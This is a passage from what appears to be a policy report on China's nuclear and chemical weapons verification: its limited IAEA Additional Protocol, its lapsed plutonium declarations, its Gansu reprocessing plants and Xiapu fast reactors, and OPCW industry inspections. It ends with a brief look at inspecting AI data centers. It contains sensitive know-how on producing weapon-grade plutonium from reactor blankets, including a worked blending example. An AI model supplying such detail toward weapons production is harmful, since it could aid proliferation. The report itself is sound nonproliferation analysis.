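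China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs states that China completed the domestic legal procedures for the Protocol's entry into force in early 2002, three years after signing it. China had no general law on atomic energy at the time. The IAEA's *Strengthening China's National Nuclear Legal Framework and Future Cooperation in Nuclear Law* (2024) reports that Chinese officials discussed a draft of one with IAEA lawyers in Vienna in October 2024, at China's request. The delegation included the China Atomic Energy Authority, which gives the written undertaking when China offers a facility for safeguards. Narrower rules governed China's duties under the Protocol for nearly 24 years, until the Atomic Energy Law took effect on 15 January 2026.

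A stronger law could make companies report more reliably, but it would not let the IAEA check whether they had. If a company hid a sale from the licensing office, the sale would be missing from China's report too. The ring magnet sale to Pakistan, for example, became public through news reports. If the Protocol had been in force, the IAEA would have learned of the sale from China's reports only if officials had known about it, decided that the magnets were on the list of equipment, and reported them.

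### Access and the rest of the text

China left out Articles 4 to 9 of the Model Additional Protocol, which contain the whole system of complementary access. Article 9 covers wide-area sampling, in which inspectors collect samples across a region to look for traces of a plant whose location they do not know.

China also left out Article 10, which requires the IAEA to tell a state what it has done under the Protocol and what it has concluded. The omission seems odd, since Article 10 gives the state a right and exposes nothing. China may have removed it because the Chinese edition of the model text, *各国和国际原子能机构关于实施保障的协定的附加议定书范本* (1997), groups Articles 4 to 10 under the heading of complementary access, and China dropped the whole group. Russia also removed the access articles but kept the reporting duty, so the IAEA must tell Russia within 60 days about activities it has carried out under the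 Protocol and send its conclusions every year.

The remaining articles could modestly affect inspections China already accepts. The Los Alamos comparison lists no Chinese changes to the model's rules on appointing inspectors, visas and communications. In the Russian text, which follows the same model, a new inspector counts as accepted unless the state objects within three months. The state must issue multiple-entry visas, valid for at least a year, within a month of a request. The IAEA may send data from its cameras and instruments to its headquarters, including by satellite.

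These rules were written largely for complementary access, but ordinary safeguards use the same people and equipment. Under the 1988 agreement, each inspector needs China's approval, but if China's Protocol has the model's rule, an inspector is now approved unless China objects. An inspector with a one-year visa could also reach the Shaanxi enrichment plant on shorter notice than one who needed a new visa for every trip.

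### The other four Protocols

The table compares the five Protocols on the points where they differ most.

| | United States | United Kingdom | France | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General exclusion | Direct national security significance | None | None | Security or national interests | None |
| Declares government-backed fuel-cycle research | Yes | If linked to a non-nuclear-weapon state | If linked | If linked | No |
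| Declares all buildings on nuclear sites | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Complementary access | Yes | Limited | Limited | No | No |
| Wide-area sampling | Yes | Only to help detect undeclared work in non-nuclear-weapon states | No | No | No |
| IAEA must report back to the state | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The American exclusion is more powerful than it appears in the table, because the United States can invoke it without giving the IAEA a reason and it covers everything under the Department of Defense. Uribe and colleagues, who otherwise praise the American Protocol, concede that the United States could in theory use the exclusion to confine inspectors to a few convenient sites or keep them out altogether. In practice, it declared several research institutions, including Department of Energy national laboratories, and according to Hiroshima for Peace it was the first nuclear-weapon state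 to host a complementary access visit. The visits there are meant to help the IAEA develop methods for use in other countries, much as HTR-PM did for safeguards on pebble fuel, rather than to catch the United States hiding anything.

The British and French Protocols have the same purpose as China's but also allow some visits. The British text (UK government, 2024) covers fuel-cycle research carried out for or with a non-nuclear-weapon state, "or otherwise relevant to" one, so a British laboratory might have to declare work that would interest a foreign enrichment program even if it had no foreign partner. Russia's research clause is narrower, covering only work for or with such a state.

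Russia's Protocol is the closest to China's. Russia declares joint research that its government funds, and operating information from selected facilities if it and the IAEA agree on what would be useful. China seems to have dropped both, but it kept the articles on exempted material and ten-year plans, which Russia left out. Russia's exclusion for "national interests" is broader than the American exclusion, since the phrase could cover almost anything. China's Protocol gives inspectors no access to any site, so China needed no exclusion to keep them away from military sites.

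### What being first was worth

China often mentions that it was the first nuclear-weapon state to bring a Protocol into force. Its Foreign Ministry's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Safeguards* (2010) cites this as evidence that China actively supports safeguards, and says China wants more countries to adopt both comprehensive agreements and Protocols.

China had less to do than the United States before its Protocol could take effect. American officials had to prepare laboratories for foreign inspectors and separate civilian from military work at sites that did both. Uribe and colleagues suggest this preparation may explain the long American delay. China had no such sites to prepare. France and Britain brought their Protocols into force on the same day as the 13 other countries then in the European Union, so their dates are weak evidence of how willing either government was.

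China brought its Protocol into force in a little over three years. Russia took seven and a half, although its Protocol also allows no access, so the light burden does not fully explain China's speed.

The influence of China's example on other countries is harder to show. The nuclear-weapon states' commitments in 1997 mattered because countries such as Germany and Japan wanted to know what the five would accept before accepting the full text themselves. Australia brought its Protocol into force in December 1997 and Japan in December 1999, more than two years before China. Both accepted complementary access. Germany's Protocol took effect in April 2004 with those of the other EU members, on a timetable that had little to do with China.

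Critics object mainly to how little the Chinese Protocol contains. Uribe and colleagues conclude that the Russian and Chinese declarations help non-proliferation more as statements of cooperation than as sources of information. Their analysis may undervalue the equipment reports, and it compares other countries' Protocols with their own government's, but they are right that the IAEA has little ability to check what China reports.

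The nuclear-weapon states have also asked other countries for more than most of them accepted themselves. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, they have argued that carrying out a Protocol should become a key standard for judging a country's commitment to the NPT. Some non-nuclear-weapon states reply that comprehensive safeguards are enough and that a Protocol would be an unnecessary burden. These states already have inspectors at all their declared nuclear plants. When China urges them to sign, it is asking them to let inspectors into other buildings too, sometimes at two hours' notice, though China accepted no such visits itself.

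China can answer that the Board let each nuclear-weapon state choose its measures, and that searching such a state for undeclared material would make little sense. But visiting an exporter's factory could help resolve a question about a foreign buyer, as in the case of the eight pumps. Britain and France had the same choice as China and agreed to some visits for that purpose.

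## Reprocessing, fast reactors and the lapsed plutonium declarations

Reprocessing plants and fast reactors are the civilian facilities that could contribute most to a weapons program. China is expanding both, and none was among the facilities the IAEA had selected there in 2023. China has not published a figure for its civilian plutonium since 2017.

### Why these facilities are sensitive

Plutonium forms in any reactor that contains uranium-238, the common isotope of uranium, because some of the atoms absorb neutrons and turn into plutonium-239. In an ordinary power reactor, the plutonium stays inside the used fuel, which is dangerously radioactive. A reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel and separates the plutonium chemically. The operator can blend it with uranium to make mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel. A bomb maker could also use the separated plutonium without enrichment.

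The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium becomes plutonium-240, which gives off stray neutrons that can start a bomb's chain reaction too early. Weapon-grade plutonium contains less than 6 percent of this isotope, and the "reactor-grade" plutonium from ordinary power reactors contains much more. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, argued in October 2025 that China could in theory use reactor-grade plutonium in weapons but probably would not, because it would affect their design and reliability.

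A fast reactor can produce much better weapons material. Its designers can surround the core with a "blanket" of natural or depleted uranium to catch escaping neutrons. The blanket's civilian purpose is to help the reactor breed more fuel than it burns, but if the operator removes it after a short time, the plutonium in it is still almost pure plutonium-239, which is ideal for weapons.

China has not published how much plutonium the blankets of its new fast reactors would produce, so the Institute scaled down from a French reactor, Superphénix. Superphénix had twice the power and was designed to produce 330 kg a year, which gives an estimate of 165 kg a year for each Chinese reactor. Scaling from a Japanese reactor gives 130 kg. China could make more weapon-grade plutonium by mixing the blanket material with plutonium of lower quality. For example, mixing 100 kg containing 97 percent plutonium-239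 with 75 kg containing 90 percent makes 175 kg at 94 percent, which is about the threshold for weapon-grade.

### The promise of 1997

In December 1992 the IAEA began meeting with the countries that held the most civilian plutonium, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Guidelines for the Management of Plutonium (INFCIRC/549)* (2004). Nine states eventually adopted common guidelines: the five nuclear-weapon states, Belgium, Germany, Japan and Switzerland. Each sent the IAEA a diplomatic note in late 1997, and the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies* (1998), also known as INFCIRC/549, reprints all the notes.

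The guidelines cover physical protection, accounting and exports. They also call for two yearly tables. One gives the state's separated civilian plutonium, including plutonium in unused MOX fuel, and the other estimates the plutonium still inside used fuel. China promised only the first.

In its note, China also promised less inspection than Britain, France and the United States did. Those three said they intended to place all plutonium in peaceful activities under international safeguards. China and Russia said this only about plutonium they moved from military to peaceful use, so China's pledge does not cover plutonium that its civilian plants separate.

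Each government announced the guidelines as its own policy. They do not provide for anyone to check the figures or to penalize a state that stops publishing them. China broke a public commitment when it stopped publishing, but it did not violate a treaty.

### China's declarations

China reported irregularly at first. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies* page lists the declarations and shows that the figures for 1999, 2000 and 2001 appeared together in September 2002. China sent the figure for 2008 with the one for 2009, in December 2010. It then reported every year until 2017.

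In its last plutonium declaration, a note dated 18 September 2017, China reported 40.9 kg of separated plutonium as of 31 December 2016. The IAEA made the note public a month later in *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2017).

The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of experts, tracks these reports. IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) found that, as of 2 March 2026, China had submitted nothing for 2017 to 2024. China had still not resumed reporting by June, when IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) again gave the 2016 figure as China's latest. The United States also missed 2023 but reported for 2024.

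China's stock is probably now about a hundred times the last declared figure. Zhang (2026), in *China has started operation of its demonstration reprocessing plant*, cites a conference report that in 2017 a pilot plant near Jiuquan in Gansu province reached its full capacity of 50 tonnes of used fuel a year. At that rate it would separate about 500 kg of plutonium a year, and Zhang estimates that China may have accumulated 4 to 5 tonnes by 2026.

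If the conference report is right, China stopped reporting just before it would have had to declare that its plutonium stock had grown more than tenfold in a year. The timing makes an oversight less likely, but it does not show whether China meant the plutonium for weapons or simply did not want to discuss it.

### The plants in Gansu

The pilot plant is at Plant 404, which once made plutonium for China's weapons. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, Vice Premier Li Peng announced a plan in 1987 to end military reprocessing there and build a civilian plant. China is now adding much larger plants at Jinta, also in Gansu, on an industrial site of the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation.

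| Facility | Capacity per year | Construction began | Status in 2026, according to Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot reprocessing plant, Jiuquan | 50 tonnes of used fuel | Not given | Producing plutonium since 2010 |
| Jinta Project I | 200 tonnes of used fuel | 2015 | Probably running since mid-2025 or earlier |
| Jinta Project II | 200 tonnes of used fuel | Late 2019 | Complete, possibly running |
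| Jinta Project III | Probably 200 tonnes of used fuel | 2023 | Under construction |
| Jinta MOX fuel plant | 20 tonnes of fuel | 2018 | Complete, unclear whether running |

The Chinese government has announced almost none of this, so Zhang worked from satellite images and commercial documents. In Zhang (2024), the evidence for Project III included one request for bids on heat exchange equipment and another on liquid waste tanks. Reprocessing needs steam, so Zhang looked for plumes above the chimneys of the site's steam plant and found them in images from November 2024 and January 2026. The plumes show that the steam plant was running, which is weaker evidence of reprocessing than a measurement of plutonium would be. Chinese accounts also indicate that Project I had started by mid-2025.

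At full capacity, Project I would separate about 2 tonnes of plutonium a year. Zhang calculates that a fast reactor of the type China is building would need about 1 tonne a year if it ran on MOX fuel. Project I alone could therefore supply two such reactors, and Project II would double the output. China's civilian stock could soon be several times its military stock, which Zhang puts at about 3 tonnes.

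China has a civilian reason to reprocess more fuel than its fast reactors need. Some Chinese accounts say that Projects II and III will relieve pressure on used-fuel storage at power stations. The plutonium from that fuel would be reactor-grade. Zhang does not rule out that China built Project III to reprocess fuel from fast reactors, which would make the project more sensitive, but has found no document showing this.

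### The reactors at Xiapu

The two CFR-600 fast reactors are on an island in Xiapu County, Fujian province. Each can produce 600 megawatts of electricity.

Drawing on Chinese sources, Zhang (2023) reported in *China started operation of its first CFR-600 breeder reactor* that the first CFR-600 reactor was running at low power by mid-2023. According to later Chinese accounts, it joined the grid in early 2024 and passed a week-long test at full power. The US Department of Defense was more doubtful. In its December 2025 report, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, it described the first reactor as "probably still undergoing testing" and the second as under construction.

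According to Zhang, the second reactor probably began trial operation in the fall of 2026, again without an official announcement. Thermal images from October show warm water, which fits this account, but the two reactors share a cooling-water outlet, so the water could have come from the first reactor.

Russia supplies the first reactor's fuel under a January 2019 contract that covers highly enriched uranium for the first seven years, and it delivered the first batch in 2022. Zhang also cites an industry source who says that the second reactor is using Russian uranium, though nobody has publicly reported a delivery. Chinascope, a website that summarizes news about China, describes a planned Russian export license for reactor fuel enriched to no more than 30.4 percent. That is above the 20 percent threshold for highly enriched uranium but far below the 90 percent typical of weapons. China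 could get later fuel loads from the MOX plant at Jinta or a uranium fuel line in Baotou.

The blanket makes plutonium even when the core burns uranium. The main legal barrier to using that plutonium in weapons is China's 2018 agreement with Russia. IPFM's *Russia to supply MOX fuel for China's CFR-600 reactor* (2024) quotes Article 8.2, which bans any military use of the materials, equipment and technology that Russia supplies, and of whatever China produces with them. IPFM's *Russian laws prohibit military use of HEU supplied to China* (2024) finds similar bans in a 1996 agreement and in Russia's export rules.

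IPFM concludes that the ban covers plutonium from both reactors. The Institute for Science and International Security objects that the 2018 agreement refers to a single demonstration reactor and so might not cover the second. But if the second reactor is burning Russian uranium, the 1996 agreement and the export rules should cover its plutonium anyway. The Institute's objection would matter more if China later switched that reactor to its own fuel and claimed to have built it without Russian technology.

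The bigger weakness is enforcement. The published terms do not provide for IAEA inspection, and the Institute doubts that Russia would notice a violation, or would confront China over one given how much it depends on China during the war in Ukraine. By contrast, the 2015 US-China agreement requires yearly exchanges of information about nuclear by-products and lets China store plutonium covered by the agreement only at sites both governments have approved.

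China does not appear to have offered any of these plants to the IAEA. The facility types that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed in April 2026 include no reprocessing plant or fast power reactor. The ministry introduced the list with "including", so the list may be incomplete, but a government keen to publicize its cooperation would be unlikely to omit such an important offer.

The lack of inspection proves little by itself. Neither of Russia's two large fast reactors was under IAEA safeguards in 2023, but Russia still publishes its plutonium figures. It declared 66.1 tonnes for the end of 2024.

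### Military use or caution?

The US Department of Defense has said that the Xiapu reactors "will reestablish China's ability to produce weapons-grade plutonium", as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. Two former American officials who support opposing parties gave a similar warning in New Paradigms Forum's *China's Quest for a Huge, Weapons-Usable Plutonium Stockpile*. China says it will use the plutonium only for peaceful purposes.

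Those who suspect military use point out that China stopped making plutonium for weapons around 1990 and is now enlarging its arsenal. The Institute thinks a large enough expansion would probably require a new source of plutonium. It also argues that China would have no reason to hide the figures if the plutonium were for power stations. The Department of Defense reported in 2023 that China had called the CFR-600 a "national defense investment project", subject to the rules for military nuclear facilities.

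That label is weaker evidence than it sounds. China's defense industry regulator also approves imports of safeguarded civilian nuclear goods, so a defense label may reflect which office is in charge of a project. The Department of Defense's statement about plutonium concerns what China will be able to do, which is easier to establish than what it intends.

The size of the Gansu plants also fits a civilian program better than a military one. The Institute estimates that the outer blanket of one CFR-600 contains just over 30 tonnes of uranium, which the existing pilot plant could process in a year. China would not need three plants of 200 tonnes each to get weapon-grade plutonium from two reactors. It also has options other than Xiapu if it wants more plutonium. The Institute describes signs that China could restart, or may already have restarted, an old military reactor at Guangyuan, where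 no promise to Russia would apply, though it considers Xiapu the better source in the long run.

If the program is civilian, the silence needs another explanation, and China has not given one. The possible reasons include:

- **Caution about a growing stock.** China would have had to publish figures that other governments might find alarming. It has itself criticized Japan on these grounds. In an April 2026 paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described Japan's reprocessing and its stock of plutonium as bringing it "only inches away" from nuclear weapons. Japan declares 8.6 tonnes at home, an amount China could pass within a few years.
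- **Bureaucracy.** China had reported late before. But its earlier delays lasted a year or two, and it has now missed eight annual reports on a table that takes up one page.
- **Relations with the United States.** The first missing report was due in 2018, as relations were getting worse. China may have seen little reason to volunteer information that Washington could use against it. But Russia's relations with the West are worse still, and it has kept reporting.

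The timing best fits the explanation that China stopped publishing its plutonium declarations out of caution about its growing stock. A military purpose is still possible, because a government that wanted to keep the option of using civilian plutonium in weapons would have the same reason to stop. No public evidence shows that China has moved any plutonium from these plants to its weapons program.

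### What evidence would help

Zhang urges China to resume its declarations. They would show whether the stock is growing as outsiders estimate, but they would be a poor test for military use. The guidelines let states round their figures to the nearest 100 kg, and one blanket produces only 130 to 165 kg of plutonium a year. Outsiders also do not know how much fuel the plants process each year, so they could not tell whether a 150 kg shortfall was due to military use or a few weeks of maintenance. China could also leave the blanket plutonium out of its declaration by classifying it as military.

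If China offered the plants for safeguards and the IAEA selected them, inspectors would learn more. At Xiapu, they could count the blanket assemblies leaving each reactor. At the reprocessing plants, they could measure the plutonium, including its share of plutonium-240. A batch with less than 3 percent plutonium-240 would almost certainly have come from a blanket, and inspectors could then check that it stayed in civilian storage or went into reactor fuel.

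The offer would have to cover the reactors, the reprocessing plants, the MOX plant and the stores together, so that the plutonium stayed under safeguards as it moved between them. Inspecting them would also be expensive. The 1988 agreement would allow up to about 1,340 inspector-days a year at a plant separating 2 tonnes of plutonium. That is more than three times the IAEA's total inspection effort in the five nuclear-weapon states in 2019, though the agency could choose to do less.

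To show that the material was permanently civilian, China would also need to give up its right of withdrawal for these plants or agree to publish every withdrawal. The condition on reprocessing in its 2015 agreement with the United States gives China a practical reason to offer at least one of the reprocessing plants.

China could also replace the uranium blankets with steel and let inspectors confirm the change. The reactors could still generate electricity but would no longer have a blanket to produce weapon-grade plutonium. China would lose the extra fuel that is one of its main civilian reasons for building the reactors, so a refusal would not be a sign of military intent.

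Signs of military use would include regular shipments of lightly used blanket fuel to Plant 404, or a separate processing line for it, while China kept both the reactors and the plutonium outside safeguards. Satellites might detect the shipments or construction, but they could not show where the plutonium went after separation.

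## Chemical weapons inspections of Chinese industry

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention check compliance with its ban partly by letting inspectors into ordinary chemical companies. All 193 members have the same duties, with no special status like that of the nuclear-weapon states in the NPT. China must therefore let the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspect commercial plants that make drugs, plastics and pesticides. By late November 2026 the OPCW had inspected China's civilian industry 570 times.

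### Which plants the Convention covers

Many chemicals that can be used in weapons also have peaceful uses. Armies used phosgene to kill soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make polycarbonate plastic. The Convention allows the sale of such chemicals but opens the plants that handle them to inspection. It lists the chemicals of most concern in three schedules. It also covers plants that make large amounts of unscheduled organic chemicals, because some of these plants have equipment that could make weapons.

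| Group | Typical chemicals | Sites open to routine inspection | How the OPCW chooses among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Nerve agents and mustard gas, with few peaceful uses | All declared facilities | Inspects them all regularly |
| Schedule 2 | Weapon ingredients with some commercial uses, such as certain flame retardants | For most ingredients, sites handling over 10 tonnes a year | By assessed risk |
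| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide and other chemicals that industry uses in bulk | Sites making over 200 tonnes a year | Weighted random selection |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | Most drugs, dyes and pesticides | Sites making over 200 tonnes a year | Weighted random selection |

Each government declares the plants on its territory. According to OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), a report on the past year is due by 31 March, and forecasts for scheduled chemicals are due before the year begins. China filed its 2026 forecasts for Schedule 2 and 3 plants on 31 October 2025, a day before the deadline.

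The Convention binds governments, so China needed domestic rules to bind companies. It issued regulations on controlled chemicals in 1995, two years before it ratified the Convention. Companies need permits to build plants for these chemicals or to make and trade them. An office in the industry ministry runs the system from day to day.

### Routine and challenge inspections

Suppose a company in Zhejiang province makes 5,000 tonnes a year of a pesticide that is not on any schedule. China has to declare the site because of its output, and the OPCW enters it in a computerized draw with similar sites around the world. The draw is partly random, but the OPCW weights it to spread inspections fairly among countries and to reflect what it knows about each site.

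If the OPCW selects the site, it gives China 120 hours' notice. Inspectors then have 24 hours at the site, unless China agrees to more. They tour the plant and review records to check that the declaration is accurate and that the company is not making scheduled chemicals, especially those on Schedule 1. Schedule 2 inspections are more demanding. The OPCW gives only 48 hours' notice, and inspectors may stay for up to 96 hours and analyze samples on site.

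If a company has a process that it doesn't want competitors to learn about, China can use managed access. For example, it can cover equipment, log off computers, or limit chemical analysis to whether scheduled chemicals are present. In a large complex, it can ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings instead of seeing them all. If it restricts access in these ways, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors by other means.

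Like nuclear accountancy, routine inspections could miss a secret plant that a government left out of its declaration. The Convention addresses this with challenge inspections, which any member can request at any location in another member state, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours to reject the request as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. The inspected state can use managed access but cannot refuse the inspection. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection.

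### Inspections in China to date

China has the world's largest chemical industry. In 2023 it declared 1,450 plant sites for the previous year, of which 1,390 were large enough for routine inspection. These made up about 28 percent of all such sites worldwide, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023).

Chinese officials often quote a single total for the OPCW inspections China has received. That total combines inspections of industry, which check China's own activities, with inspections of the recovery and destruction of chemical weapons that Japanese forces left in China in 1945. China hosts the latter inspections, but Japan has the duty to destroy the weapons.

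The table separates the two where possible. The figures come from the Foreign Ministry's report, an earlier account by the same ministry, the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), and an announcement by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology on 1 December 2026.

| Up to | All inspections | Industry | Other |
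|---|---|---|---|
| June 2011 | 260 | Not given | Not given |
| April 2023 | 621 | 475 | 146, all concerning abandoned weapons |
| End of 2024 | 701 | 508 | 193 |
| 28 November 2026 | Not given | 570 | Not given |

The industry figures for 2023 and 2024 are not quite comparable, because the 2023 figure covers every inspection under the Convention's article on permitted chemical activities, while the 2024 figure covers only civilian plants. The difference is probably inspections at the Institute of Chemical Defence, a military institute that is China's one declared small-scale facility for Schedule 1 chemicals. The OPCW inspected a Schedule 1 facility in China in 2022. As far as the public record shows, China has never let the IAEA inspect a comparable military laboratory.

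The latest inspections show the system's wide reach. In the week of 22 November 2026, inspectors visited a drug company and a fine-chemicals company in Shaoxing and a third company in Chuzhou, about 300 kilometers away. Two weeks earlier, the industry ministry reported, they visited two plants in Jiangsu province and a Mitsubishi plastics plant in Shanghai that makes a Schedule 3 chemical. The IAEA's inspections in China, nearly all of them at the Shaanxi enrichment plant in 2019, are far more thorough than a one-day inspection of a pesticide factory, but they cover much less of the nuclear industry than the chemical inspections cover of the chemical industry.

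The industry ministry said that all six companies had passed and that their activities matched their declarations. The OPCW keeps its inspection reports confidential, so outsiders have to rely on the ministry for the results. A company may also pass despite mistakes in its declaration. In a position paper on industry verification, China (2023) listed the errors that inspectors most often find in members' declarations, such as a wrong production capacity or number of plants, and blamed many of them on unclear instructions.

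China had 28 civilian inspections in the first 11 months of 2026, equal to about 2 percent of its inspectable sites. The load on China is light partly because of a ceiling. A country can receive no more Schedule 3 and unscheduled-chemical inspections in a year, taken together, than the lower of these two figures:

3 + 5% of its declared sites in the two groups, or 20

A country reaches the cap of 20 inspections a year once it has 340 sites. Without the cap, the formula would allow around 70 a year in China, but China's other thousand or so sites do not raise its limit. The cap does not cover inspections for Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals, so at least eight of China's 28 inspections in 2026 must have been for those chemicals.

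Industrial sites outside China are more likely to be inspected than sites in China. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* welcomed a budget for 241 industry inspections worldwide in 2027. If about 30 of them take place in China, a Chinese site would have roughly a 2 percent chance of inspection, compared with 6 percent for a site elsewhere, based on 2023 site numbers. China is right that it receives more inspections than any other member, but it receives fewer than its share of the world's plants would suggest.

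### What China has bargained for

China's main demand in the negotiations concerned Japan. In February 1992, the Chinese delegate, Hu, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that about 2 million abandoned munitions still awaited destruction and that there were more than 2,000 direct victims (Hu 1992, *Final Record of the 614th Plenary Meeting*). Hu wanted the treaty to require states to destroy the weapons they had abandoned. Hu also named challenge inspection and the verification of civilian industry as major unresolved issues.

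Challenge inspection was difficult for other governments too. Cooper (1990), a British adviser at the talks, recalled in *Inspections on Request* that negotiators had first conceived it as a dramatic last resort and then had trouble agreeing how far it should reach. In June 1992 the chairman circulated the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), which presented a compromise package covering the major issues, including abandoned weapons and both types of inspection. China got the clause it wanted on abandoned weapons and accepted a treaty that contained the inspections.

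Japan has been slow to meet its obligation. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports China's complaint that Japan has missed four deadlines and may miss a fifth in 2027. China has repeatedly asked the OPCW to monitor Japan's work more closely, so its support for inspection depends a good deal on whose conduct is being inspected.

Since joining, China has tried to limit both kinds of industry-related inspection without rejecting either. China's *Position Paper* (2008) accepted challenge inspection as an "important and unique verification tool" but called for members to try consultation first whenever possible. It also described abuse of the right to request a challenge inspection as a violation of the Convention and called for penalties. Such penalties would make requests riskier for governments, especially if the inspectors found nothing. The Convention already lets the Executive Council consider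 charging an abusive requester for the inspection.

China's arguments about routine inspection have mainly concerned how the OPCW distributes its visits. A second *Position Paper* (2008), on verification, said that plants making unscheduled chemicals posed the lowest risk and that members should change the method for selecting plants only by consensus. Requiring consensus would have given China a veto over any new method that sent it more inspectors. The claim about risk is debatable, because some of these plants can switch quickly between products, and some already handle the phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine compounds closest to weapons chemistry.

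By 2023 China had more specific proposals. One was to treat a site as uninspected again once enough time had passed since its first inspection. The OPCW gives priority to unscheduled-chemical sites that it has not yet visited, and it expected that within five to eight years only 30 countries would still have such sites, down from 50. This would concentrate inspections in countries with large industries. China's proposal would bring smaller countries back into the draw. It is a reasonable reading of the Convention, which calls for an equitable geographical spread. It would also help China, although the ceiling of 20 already limits how many more of these inspections China could receive.

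China also wanted fewer repeat visits to some Schedule 2 sites. Sales of phosphorus-based flame retardants had grown so much that their chemical family accounted for 60 to 70 percent of declared Schedule 2 facilities. China argued that these chemicals had become ordinary commercial products and that members should reassess their risk. The Convention sets no national limit on Schedule 2 inspections, so the number in China could keep growing, and less frequent visits would reduce it.

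China has been accommodating about practical arrangements. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it let inspectors visit in two consecutive weeks, arrive during public holidays and use five temporary points of entry. It also published a catalog of about 9,000 organic chemicals, after checking it with the OPCW, to help companies work out what to declare. In November 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs again called for reform of industry inspections.

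### The dispute over compliance

When it ratified the Convention, China declared that it had once run a small offensive chemical weapons program. According to NTI's *China Chemical Overview*, China has consistently said that it dismantled the program.

The United States has said since 2021 that it cannot certify China's compliance. The US State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024) gives two reasons. Scientists at a Chinese military institute had expressed interest in military uses of drugs such as fentanyl, which can incapacitate or kill people who inhale it, and other organizations had carried out military research on animal venoms and marine toxins. The report goes further on Burma, Iran, Russia and Syria, which it certifies as violating the Convention. The Washington Times (2025) quotes a senior US official repeating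 the concern about China at an OPCW conference in November 2024.

China replied in November 2023 that it does not use fentanyl for law enforcement. But it had opposed a 2021 decision by the Convention's members that spraying such drugs is inconsistent with law enforcement. China, Iran, Russia and Syria argued that the Convention lets each state choose its own policing methods, as long as the types and quantities of chemicals suit that purpose. That argument supports a legal right to use these chemicals but leaves the American question about military research largely unanswered.

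Visits to pesticide factories cannot settle this dispute, which is about the purpose of research at the military institute. A challenge inspection could reach the institute, but finding a small amount of fentanyl there would prove little, because research for medicine or protection is legal. In most cases, the State Department prefers to try diplomacy before a challenge inspection, a position close to what China asked for in 2008. It raised this matter with China in bilateral talks instead.

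China resists most firmly when the OPCW tries to identify who used chemical weapons. In 2018 it voted against the decision that led to a team for doing this in Syria, and then voted against the OPCW's budget for five years because it funded the team's work. In *Statement by Ambassador TAN Jian*, Tan (2025) still maintained that such teams exceed the Convention's mandate. He also pointed out that China pays over 20 percent of the OPCW's budget and has received more than 500 industry inspections.

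### Why China accepted more than in the nuclear case

The Convention and the 1988 nuclear agreement differ on four points that affect how much control China keeps.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Nuclear safeguards agreement of 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the site | The OPCW, from every declared site above the thresholds. Another member can also name any location for a challenge inspection | The IAEA, from a list that China writes |
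| Can China withdraw a site? | Not while the plant's activities exceed the thresholds. China could leave the whole treaty on 90 days' notice, citing extraordinary events | Yes, by giving notice |
| Do rivals have the same duty? | Yes, including the United States, Japan, India and Russia | Only partly. The other nuclear-weapon states also volunteer, on varying terms, while non-nuclear-weapon states must accept far more |
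| What does refusal cost? | A breach of the treaty, possible loss of voting rights and referral to the United Nations | Nothing under the agreement if China first removes the facility from its list |

Syria is the main example of the penalties. OPCW members suspended Syria's vote and its right to hold office in the organization in April 2021, after its government had used chemical weapons (Foundation for Defense of Democracies [FDD], 2025). China voted against the suspension but had no veto, which it would have had over a binding measure in the Security Council. Nobody has tested how members would respond if a country as important as China turned inspectors away from a single factory.

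Three of these differences make the Convention harder to accept. China gave up control over which sites inspectors see, gave up the right to withdraw sites, and exposed itself to penalties. These terms help explain why China keeps cooperating as a member, but not why it joined. It may have joined because the Convention imposes equal duties on its members. Chinese companies face inspection, but so do their competitors in Germany, Japan and the United States, which removes the complaint about commercial disadvantage that the nuclear-weapon states' voluntary offers were meant to soften. China, India, Japan, Russia and the United States all met the deadline for declarations covering 2025. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025* records that Britain, another nuclear-weapon state, submitted all its declarations on time.

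The dates of ratification fit this explanation. China's legislature approved the Convention in 1996, but China ratified it only on 25 April 1997, the same day as the United States. China may have been waiting to see whether the United States would accept the same inspections. But the Convention entered into force four days later, so both governments may instead have wanted to be members from the first day. China did not wait for Russia, which joined that December.

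Equal duties are probably only part of the explanation, because China also had less to hide about chemical weapons than about nuclear weapons. It had told the OPCW that its offensive chemical program was over, but it has an active nuclear arsenal. A nuclear treaty that imposed the same duties on every country would have brought inspectors close to weapons work that China considers essential, and China might have refused to join. The chemical case therefore cannot show how China would respond to equal inspection in a field where it has an important military program to protect.

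The Convention also gave China benefits that the nuclear offer did not. China got a legal claim on Japan for the abandoned weapons. Membership also protected its trade, because members generally may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside the Convention. As China's chemical industry has grown, leaving the Convention has become more expensive.

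## How a voluntary offer would work for AI data centers

A state could open some of its AI data centers to inspection on the terms of China's 1988 nuclear agreement, choosing which sites to offer and keeping the right to withdraw them. At a selected data center, inspectors could count the chips using existing methods. To find out what the chips had been computing, they would need records and equipment that are mostly still in development.

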